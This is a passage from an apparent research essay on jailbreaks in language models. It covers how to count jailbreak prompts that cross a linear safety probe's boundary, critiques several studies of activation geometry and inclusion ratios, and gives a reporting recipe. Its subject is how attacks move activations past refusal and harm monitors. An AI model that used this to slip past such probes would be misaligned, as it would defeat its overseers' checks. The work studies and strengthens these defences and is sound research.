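A probe on the full activations avoids the problems with seeds and refitting, but its crossing fraction still comes from a limited number of prompts. If 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts fall on the harmless side, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.40, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 31% to 50%.

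The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Researchers often make several jailbreak prompts from each request, and versions of the same request tend to be similar, so ten versions of each of ten requests provide less information than one version of each of 100 requests. To allow for this, researchers can resample whole requests, with all their versions, and recalculate the fraction each time.

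The boundary also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts. Suppose that 20% of unmodified harmful prompts and 90% of harmless ones fall on the harmless side. Half of the 40% may then be nothing more than the probe's usual error rate. To correct for this, let h be the share of unmodified harmful prompts on the harmless side, b the share of harmless prompts there, and m the share of jailbreak prompts that score like harmless ones. If the remaining jailbreak prompts score like unmodified harmful ones, then

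C = m · b + (1 − m) · h

and therefore

m = (C − h) / (b − h) = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.29.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction widens the range of uncertainty. If h and b are known exactly, the 95% range for m is 16% to 43%. If each is also estimated from 100 prompts, the range is about 13% to 45%. A poor boundary widens it much more. With h at 40% and b at 50%, a change of one percentage point in C changes m by ten points.

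The error rates can be large. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, 26 of 100 harmless prompts (95% interval 18% to 35%) got no answer when a probe on a middle layer guarded the model. The model refused 8 of the 100 without the probe, so the probe caused most of the 26 failures to answer, but perhaps not all.

The correction works only if jailbreak prompts are a mixture, with each one scoring like either an ordinary harmful prompt or an ordinary harmless one. If they instead form a third group close to the boundary, the formula still gives 29%, but no distinct group makes up 29% of the prompts. A crossing fraction of 10% would give m = −14%, an impossible share that could only come from chance or a false assumption.

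A good deal of evidence goes against the assumption. Zhou and colleagues found that a linear classifier could sort harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts into three classes almost perfectly, which wouldn't be possible if each jailbreak prompt looked like one of the other two kinds. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that jailbreak, refused and harmless inputs were also clearly separable in three models that take images as well as text, whether measured with PCA plots, cosine distances or linear probes.

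Groups that differ in the full activation space could still have similar scores on one probe, and the correction only requires the scores to behave like a mixture. The researcher can check this with the histogram. If m is 29%, the histogram of jailbreak scores should look like a weighted sum of the other two, with 29% of the weight on the harmless histogram and 71% on the harmful one. A single peak at zero would rule this out, and the researcher should then report C, h and b without the correction.

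### Gao's larger samples

Gao and colleagues show how much the apparent position of jailbreak prompts can depend on the sample. They collected 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless, 8,556 harmful and 3,951 jailbreak prompts made with seven attack methods. They recorded the last-token activation at each of the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B-v1.3, an open chat model. Almost half of the jailbreak prompts came from one method, and all of them derive from the roughly 520 requests in AdvBench, so the overall share that crosses a boundary would mostly describe one kind of attack on a fairly small set of requests.

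They used these prompts to repeat, with larger samples, plots from three earlier studies: *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024), and a study by Shen and colleagues.

| Earlier study | Plot | Prompts of each type | Jailbreak prompts in the small sample | Larger sample | Jailbreak prompts in the larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | PCA, layer 0 | 100 | Mostly on the harmless side | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless | Half with the harmful prompts |
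| Zhao, Dou and Huang | PCA, layer 27 | 60 | Close to the harmless prompts | 500 of each type | Apart from both groups |
| Shen and colleagues | t-SNE, layer 14 | 60 | Between the two groups | 500 of each type | On the harmful side |

In the first row, Gao and colleagues enlarged only the samples of harmful and harmless prompts. The jailbreak prompts seem to have changed sides because the axes and the fitted line changed. Most of them appear to cross the boundary in the plot with the smaller samples, compared with about half in the plot with the larger ones.

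These comparisons are good evidence that a fraction read from 60 or 100 prompts of each type is unreliable, but weaker evidence of why. The larger harmful sample drew on several datasets, so it may also have been more varied, and variety alone could change the PCA axes.

A straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts only in the small layer-0 sample, which is also unsurprising because perfect separation becomes harder as a sample grows. A line that is wrong about 1% of prompts has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, but it will make about 100 mistakes on 10,000. The line is equally good in both cases, so its error rate would be a better measure than whether it separates the groups perfectly.

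Gao and colleagues used multidimensional scaling instead of t-SNE for their main plots. This method places dots so that the distances between them match the distances between activations as closely as possible. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped on these plots in most layers, and Gao and colleagues concluded that no linear boundary separates the two.

That doesn't follow, because multidimensional scaling, like t-SNE, works from distances, and a direction that separates the two groups perfectly may contribute very little to the distances. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers suggest that such a direction exists in a closely related model, Vicuna-7B-v1.5. A linear classifier that sorted prompts into harmless, harmful and jailbreak was 86.0% accurate at layer 0, 97.3% at layer 2 and 99.1% at layer 5. Those prompts came from fewer sources, and differences between the sources probably made the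 task easier, so the result doesn't show whether such a direction exists for Gao and colleagues' data.

A linear classifier fitted to the original activations could show how well a hyperplane separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The dataset has 28,556 prompts, about seven times the number of dimensions in the activations. With that many prompts, a hyperplane has practically no chance of separating random labels, so a good fit to the real labels would be informative even before anyone tested the classifier on new prompts.

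### The closed boundary and the inclusion ratio

Gao and colleagues' main evidence that harmful prompts occupy a closed region was that the model refused less often as they pushed harmful activations farther in random directions. This test could in principle distinguish a closed region from a flat boundary. A random push moves about half of the prompts towards a flat boundary and the rest away from it, so no more than about half could cross, however long the push. A single flat boundary at that layer therefore couldn't explain a refusal rate far below 50%.

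But a long random push could also damage the model's processing in general. Gao and colleagues counted a response as a successful defence if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a garbled response without one would count as a successful attack. In one example, the model refused after a push of 5 units, complied after 30, refused again after 80 in a reply that began mid-sentence, and complied after 100. This doesn't look like a prompt crossing one clear boundary. As a control, harmless prompts could be pushed by the same distances to check whether the answers still make sense.

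They also found that the distance at which refusals fell fastest was greater in deeper layers, which they interpret as a larger safe region. But activations usually have larger values in deeper layers, so a push of 20 units may simply be a proportionally smaller disturbance there.

Gao and colleagues' nearest equivalent to a crossing fraction is the inclusion ratio, the share of jailbreak prompts inside the harmful region. Their appendix shows that they computed it from the activations, not from positions on a plot. For each layer, they found a ball with centre c and radius r that contains 80% of the 8,556 harmful prompts, and then calculated the following, where a is a jailbreak prompt's activation:

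inclusion ratio = (number of jailbreak prompts with ‖a − c‖ ≤ r) / (number of jailbreak prompts)

The ratio was below 0.4, so more than 60% of jailbreak prompts were outside the ball. By construction, 20% of the harmful prompts were outside it too. The paper gives no figure for harmless prompts, so we can't tell how well the ball separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it also contained 70% of the harmless prompts, for example, a prompt's position inside the ball would be weak evidence that it was harmful.

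The share of prompts inside a ball in thousands of dimensions also depends heavily on how widely the prompts are spread. Suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all the harmful prompts are then about 64 from the centre, and a ball with a radius of 64.6 contains 80% of them. If a second group has the same centre but a standard deviation of 1.02, its prompts are about 65.3 from the centre and only 17% are inside the ball. An inclusion ratio below 0.4 could therefore come from slightly more varied prompts that haven't moved in any particular direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which would make the effect weaker.

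*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) also draws closed regions around harmful activations, but tests them on both harmful and harmless prompts. It draws the regions from 9,900 harmful texts, then counts how many of another 100 harmful texts fall inside and how many of 100 harmless texts fall outside. The same two counts would make the inclusion ratio much easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues used their idea to build a defence that limits how far each coordinate of an activation can be from its average. The defence raised the inclusion ratio to 1 for every type of attack. But pulling the coordinates towards their averages will tend to put any prompt inside a ball around the centre, so this isn't strong evidence that the region matters. The model's responses are a better test. With the defence, Vicuna-7B's refusal rate rose from 4% to 100% for one attack method but only from 6% to 44% for another,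 even though all the jailbreak activations were inside the "harmful" region.

### How far prompts move along one direction

A distance can be more informative than a count because it shows how far prompts went past the boundary. Lin and colleagues measured distances along the "acceptance direction", which runs from the centre of the harmful prompts on their PCA plot to the centre of the harmless ones. They projected the averages of the original requests, the failed jailbreak prompts and the successful ones onto this direction.

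Their distances are easier to compare across models when given as percentages of the way from the harmful centre (0%) to the harmless centre (100%). In the table, A, B and C are the three attack methods.

| Model | Original requests | A: failed / successful | B: failed / successful | C: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
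| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |

In the Llama models, successful prompts had moved farther than failed ones with all three methods, which supports Lin and colleagues' hypothesis that moving in this direction helps an attack. In Gemma, where harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated to begin with, failed prompts made with method C had moved slightly farther than successful ones.

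It is also risky to treat the halfway point as the model's boundary. In Llama 2 7B, the average successful prompt made with method A was exactly halfway. If the prompts are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would count as not having crossed, although the model answered all of them. The average failed prompt made with method C was past the halfway point. Whether a prompt works therefore depends on the method of attack as well as the distance. The model may not have refused all of the failed prompts, because Lin and colleagues also counted a prompt as failed if the response was off topic.

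In Llama 3 8B, the original requests were already 28% of the way from the harmful centre to the harmless one. They came from AdvBench and the harmful centre came from other prompts, so this offset probably reflects differences between the datasets. Measuring each jailbreak prompt from its own original request would remove it.

These measurements are possible because PCA, unlike t-SNE, is linear and has fixed axes. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* gives much the same reason for preferring PCA in its study of how attacks move prompts.

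### Counting with a frozen probe

The same paper counts crossings with frozen probes, which don't change after training. The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer of DSQwen2-14B, a reasoning model, on 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. They tested the probes on 100 new prompts of each kind, first unmodified and then with a weaker and a stronger version of an attack. They also applied the attack's changes to the harmless prompts, which many studies don't do.

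On unmodified prompts, the probes were almost perfect in nearly every layer. Under attack, they still classified nearly all the harmless prompts correctly, but in most layers they classified nearly all the harmful ones as harmless. The crossing fraction in those layers was therefore close to 100%, and it needs hardly any correction because the probes' error rates were near zero. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with the activations reduced to 64 PCA components, fitted only to unmodified training prompts. With 1,000 training prompts in 64 dimensions, a probe is much less able to fit accidental patterns.

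The counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the attack "selectively" moves harmful prompts across the boundary. Suppose harmful prompts normally score 5 and harmless ones −5, and the attack lowers every score by 8. The harmful prompts now score −3 and the harmless ones −13, so the probe classifies both as harmless, as in the experiment, although both groups moved by the same amount and are as far apart as before. In the paper's PCA plots, the two groups shift in similar directions, which fits this explanation fairly well.

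The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would help to distinguish the two cases. It stays at 1 in the example, but would fall towards 0.5 if the attack had mixed the harmful prompts with the harmless ones. It would have to be calculated from attacked harmful prompts and harmless prompts with the same changes. The paper doesn't report it.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) shows that such a shift can happen, although in that case the model changed instead of the prompts. The researchers trained probes on six safety-trained models, then gave the models further training that cut their refusals of harmful requests from more than 90% to 6% or less. They applied the old probes, unchanged, to the same prompts in the altered models.

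In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997. Across all six models after the heaviest damage, the range was 0.750 to 0.995. But the old threshold's accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%. The farther the scores had shifted, the worse the accuracy. In some of the models, the probes were about as accurate as if they had classified every prompt as harmless. Most of the ranking had survived in those models, but someone who reported only the crossing fraction would conclude that they no longer distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

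Lee and colleagues then moved the threshold using only harmless prompts, setting it so that 5% of a sample of them would score above it. This improved accuracy in many cases but lowered it in some. They also ran a stricter test on Llama, with separate prompts for training the probe, setting the threshold and measuring the result. The average accuracy over the two classes rose from 60% to 71%. The probes' AUROC in this test ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompts, so at the lower end the probes had little advantage.

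The surviving ranking is weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models without safety training and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Most of the ability to separate these prompts must therefore come from the original training on text. The prompts all came from one dataset, so differences between sources are unlikely to explain the result. By contrast, when the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, word frequencies alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.992.

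A threshold can also fail when only the type of prompt changes. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) separately tests whether the score and its threshold still work on matched harmful and harmless requests.

### Crossing compared with answering

A crossing fraction is mainly of interest if it tells us something about what the model does. To check this, a researcher needs both results for every prompt. Suppose that a probe puts 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts on the harmless side and that the model answers 55:

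| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side of the probe | 30 | 10 |
| Harmful side of the probe | 25 | 35 |

The model answered 75% of the prompts that crossed the boundary and 42% of those that didn't, so crossing is related to answering. But 25 of the 55 answered prompts never crossed. If the researcher had kept only successful attacks, as many studies do, the right-hand column would be empty and nobody could tell whether crossing and answering were related.

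Published results often show a large difference between crossing and answering. The reasoning model DSQwen2-14B is an example:

| | Harmful prompts on the harmless side of the probe | Unsafe final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Almost none | 50% |
| Weaker attack | Nearly all, in most layers | 65% |
| Stronger attack | Nearly all, in most layers | 94% |

Without an attack, the probes classified nearly all harmful prompts as harmful, yet the model answered half of the AdvBench requests unsafely. The weaker attack moved nearly all harmful prompts across the probe boundary but raised the share of unsafe answers by only 15 percentage points. The probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, and the model then writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer, so whether it complies can still change after the probe's reading.

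Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can recognize a jailbreak prompt without refusing it. Their linear classifier sorted the three kinds of prompt about equally well in Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B by layer 5, but attacks succeeded about 5% of the time on Llama 2 and 65% on Vicuna.

A probe may add little protection even when few prompts cross the boundary. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on Llama 2 flagged 514 of 800 jailbreak prompts, so 36% crossed. Blocking the flagged prompts barely changed the number of successful attacks, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

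Two studies can disagree about what share of successful jailbreak prompts crosses the boundary. Zhao, Dou and Huang trained classifiers on ordinary user prompts and on harmful ones that the model had refused, then tested them on jailbreak prompts that the model had failed to refuse. The classifiers for roughly the first 12 layers flagged more than 80% of these jailbreak prompts as harmful, and the classifiers for later layers flagged a smaller share. In the other study, He et al. trained probes on AdvBench requests and harmless versions of them. In roughly the first 10 layers, these probes classified most successful jailbreak prompts as safe. In the last 10, they classified prompts from some attack methods as harmful but still classified prompts from others as safe.

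Both studies included Llama 2 and Vicuna models, so the difference probably comes from the training data and the choice of attacks. He and colleagues' probes for Llama 2 became highly accurate only around the 10th layer, so their classifications in earlier layers are less reliable. Zhao, Dou and Huang's 80% is also hard to interpret by itself, because it counts only jailbreak prompts and a classifier that flagged nearly everything would also reach it.

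The share may also depend on which property the boundary measures. Experiments by Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still comply, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) adopts the same conclusion. *HARC* found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers, and proposes that some attacks suppress refusal whether or not the signal of harm remains. If so, a prompt could cross a refusal boundary without crossing a harmfulness boundary in the same layer.

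Measuring the answers is also difficult. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses both by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard, a model that judges whether a response is safe. The two methods disagreed on about 11% of responses. Most of these contained no refusal phrase but were still safe, for example because they restated the request and called it illegal. The share of prompts that crosses a boundary may therefore agree with one definition of refusal but not another.

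### A reporting recipe

A researcher can make a crossing fraction meaningful with a few hundred prompts and a linear probe:

1. Train the probe on the full activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and fix the layer, token and threshold before looking at any jailbreak prompts.
2. On new prompts, report the share of harmful and the share of harmless prompts on the harmless side, along with the AUROC.
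3. For the jailbreak prompts, give all four counts from the paired table, separately for each attack method.
4. Rewrite some harmless requests in the same way, and report the AUROC between these and the jailbreak prompts. A high AUROC with a high crossing fraction suggests that the scores have shifted together.
5. Give a 95% interval, resampling by original request if there are several versions of each.
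6. Sample several responses to every jailbreak prompt, including those that fail, and compare the answers with the probe's classifications. Count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant or garbled text separately.
7. Show the histogram of scores. Add the corrected share only if the jailbreak scores look like a mixture of the other two groups.

If the paper also includes a t-SNE map, its caption can say that the percentages come from the probe. With the made-up figures used above, and an invented AUROC for the rewritten prompts, the result would take only a few lines:

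"We used a linear probe at layer 16 of 32, on the last token of the request. On new prompts, 20% of harmful and 90% of harmless requests fell on the harmless side. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 40 fell on the harmless side (95% interval 31% to 50%), including 28 of the 80 whose original requests were on the harmful side. The probe separated the jailbreak prompts from harmless requests rewritten in the same way with an AUROC of 0.81. The model answered 30 of the 40 jailbreak prompts on the harmless side and 25 of the 60 on the harmful side."
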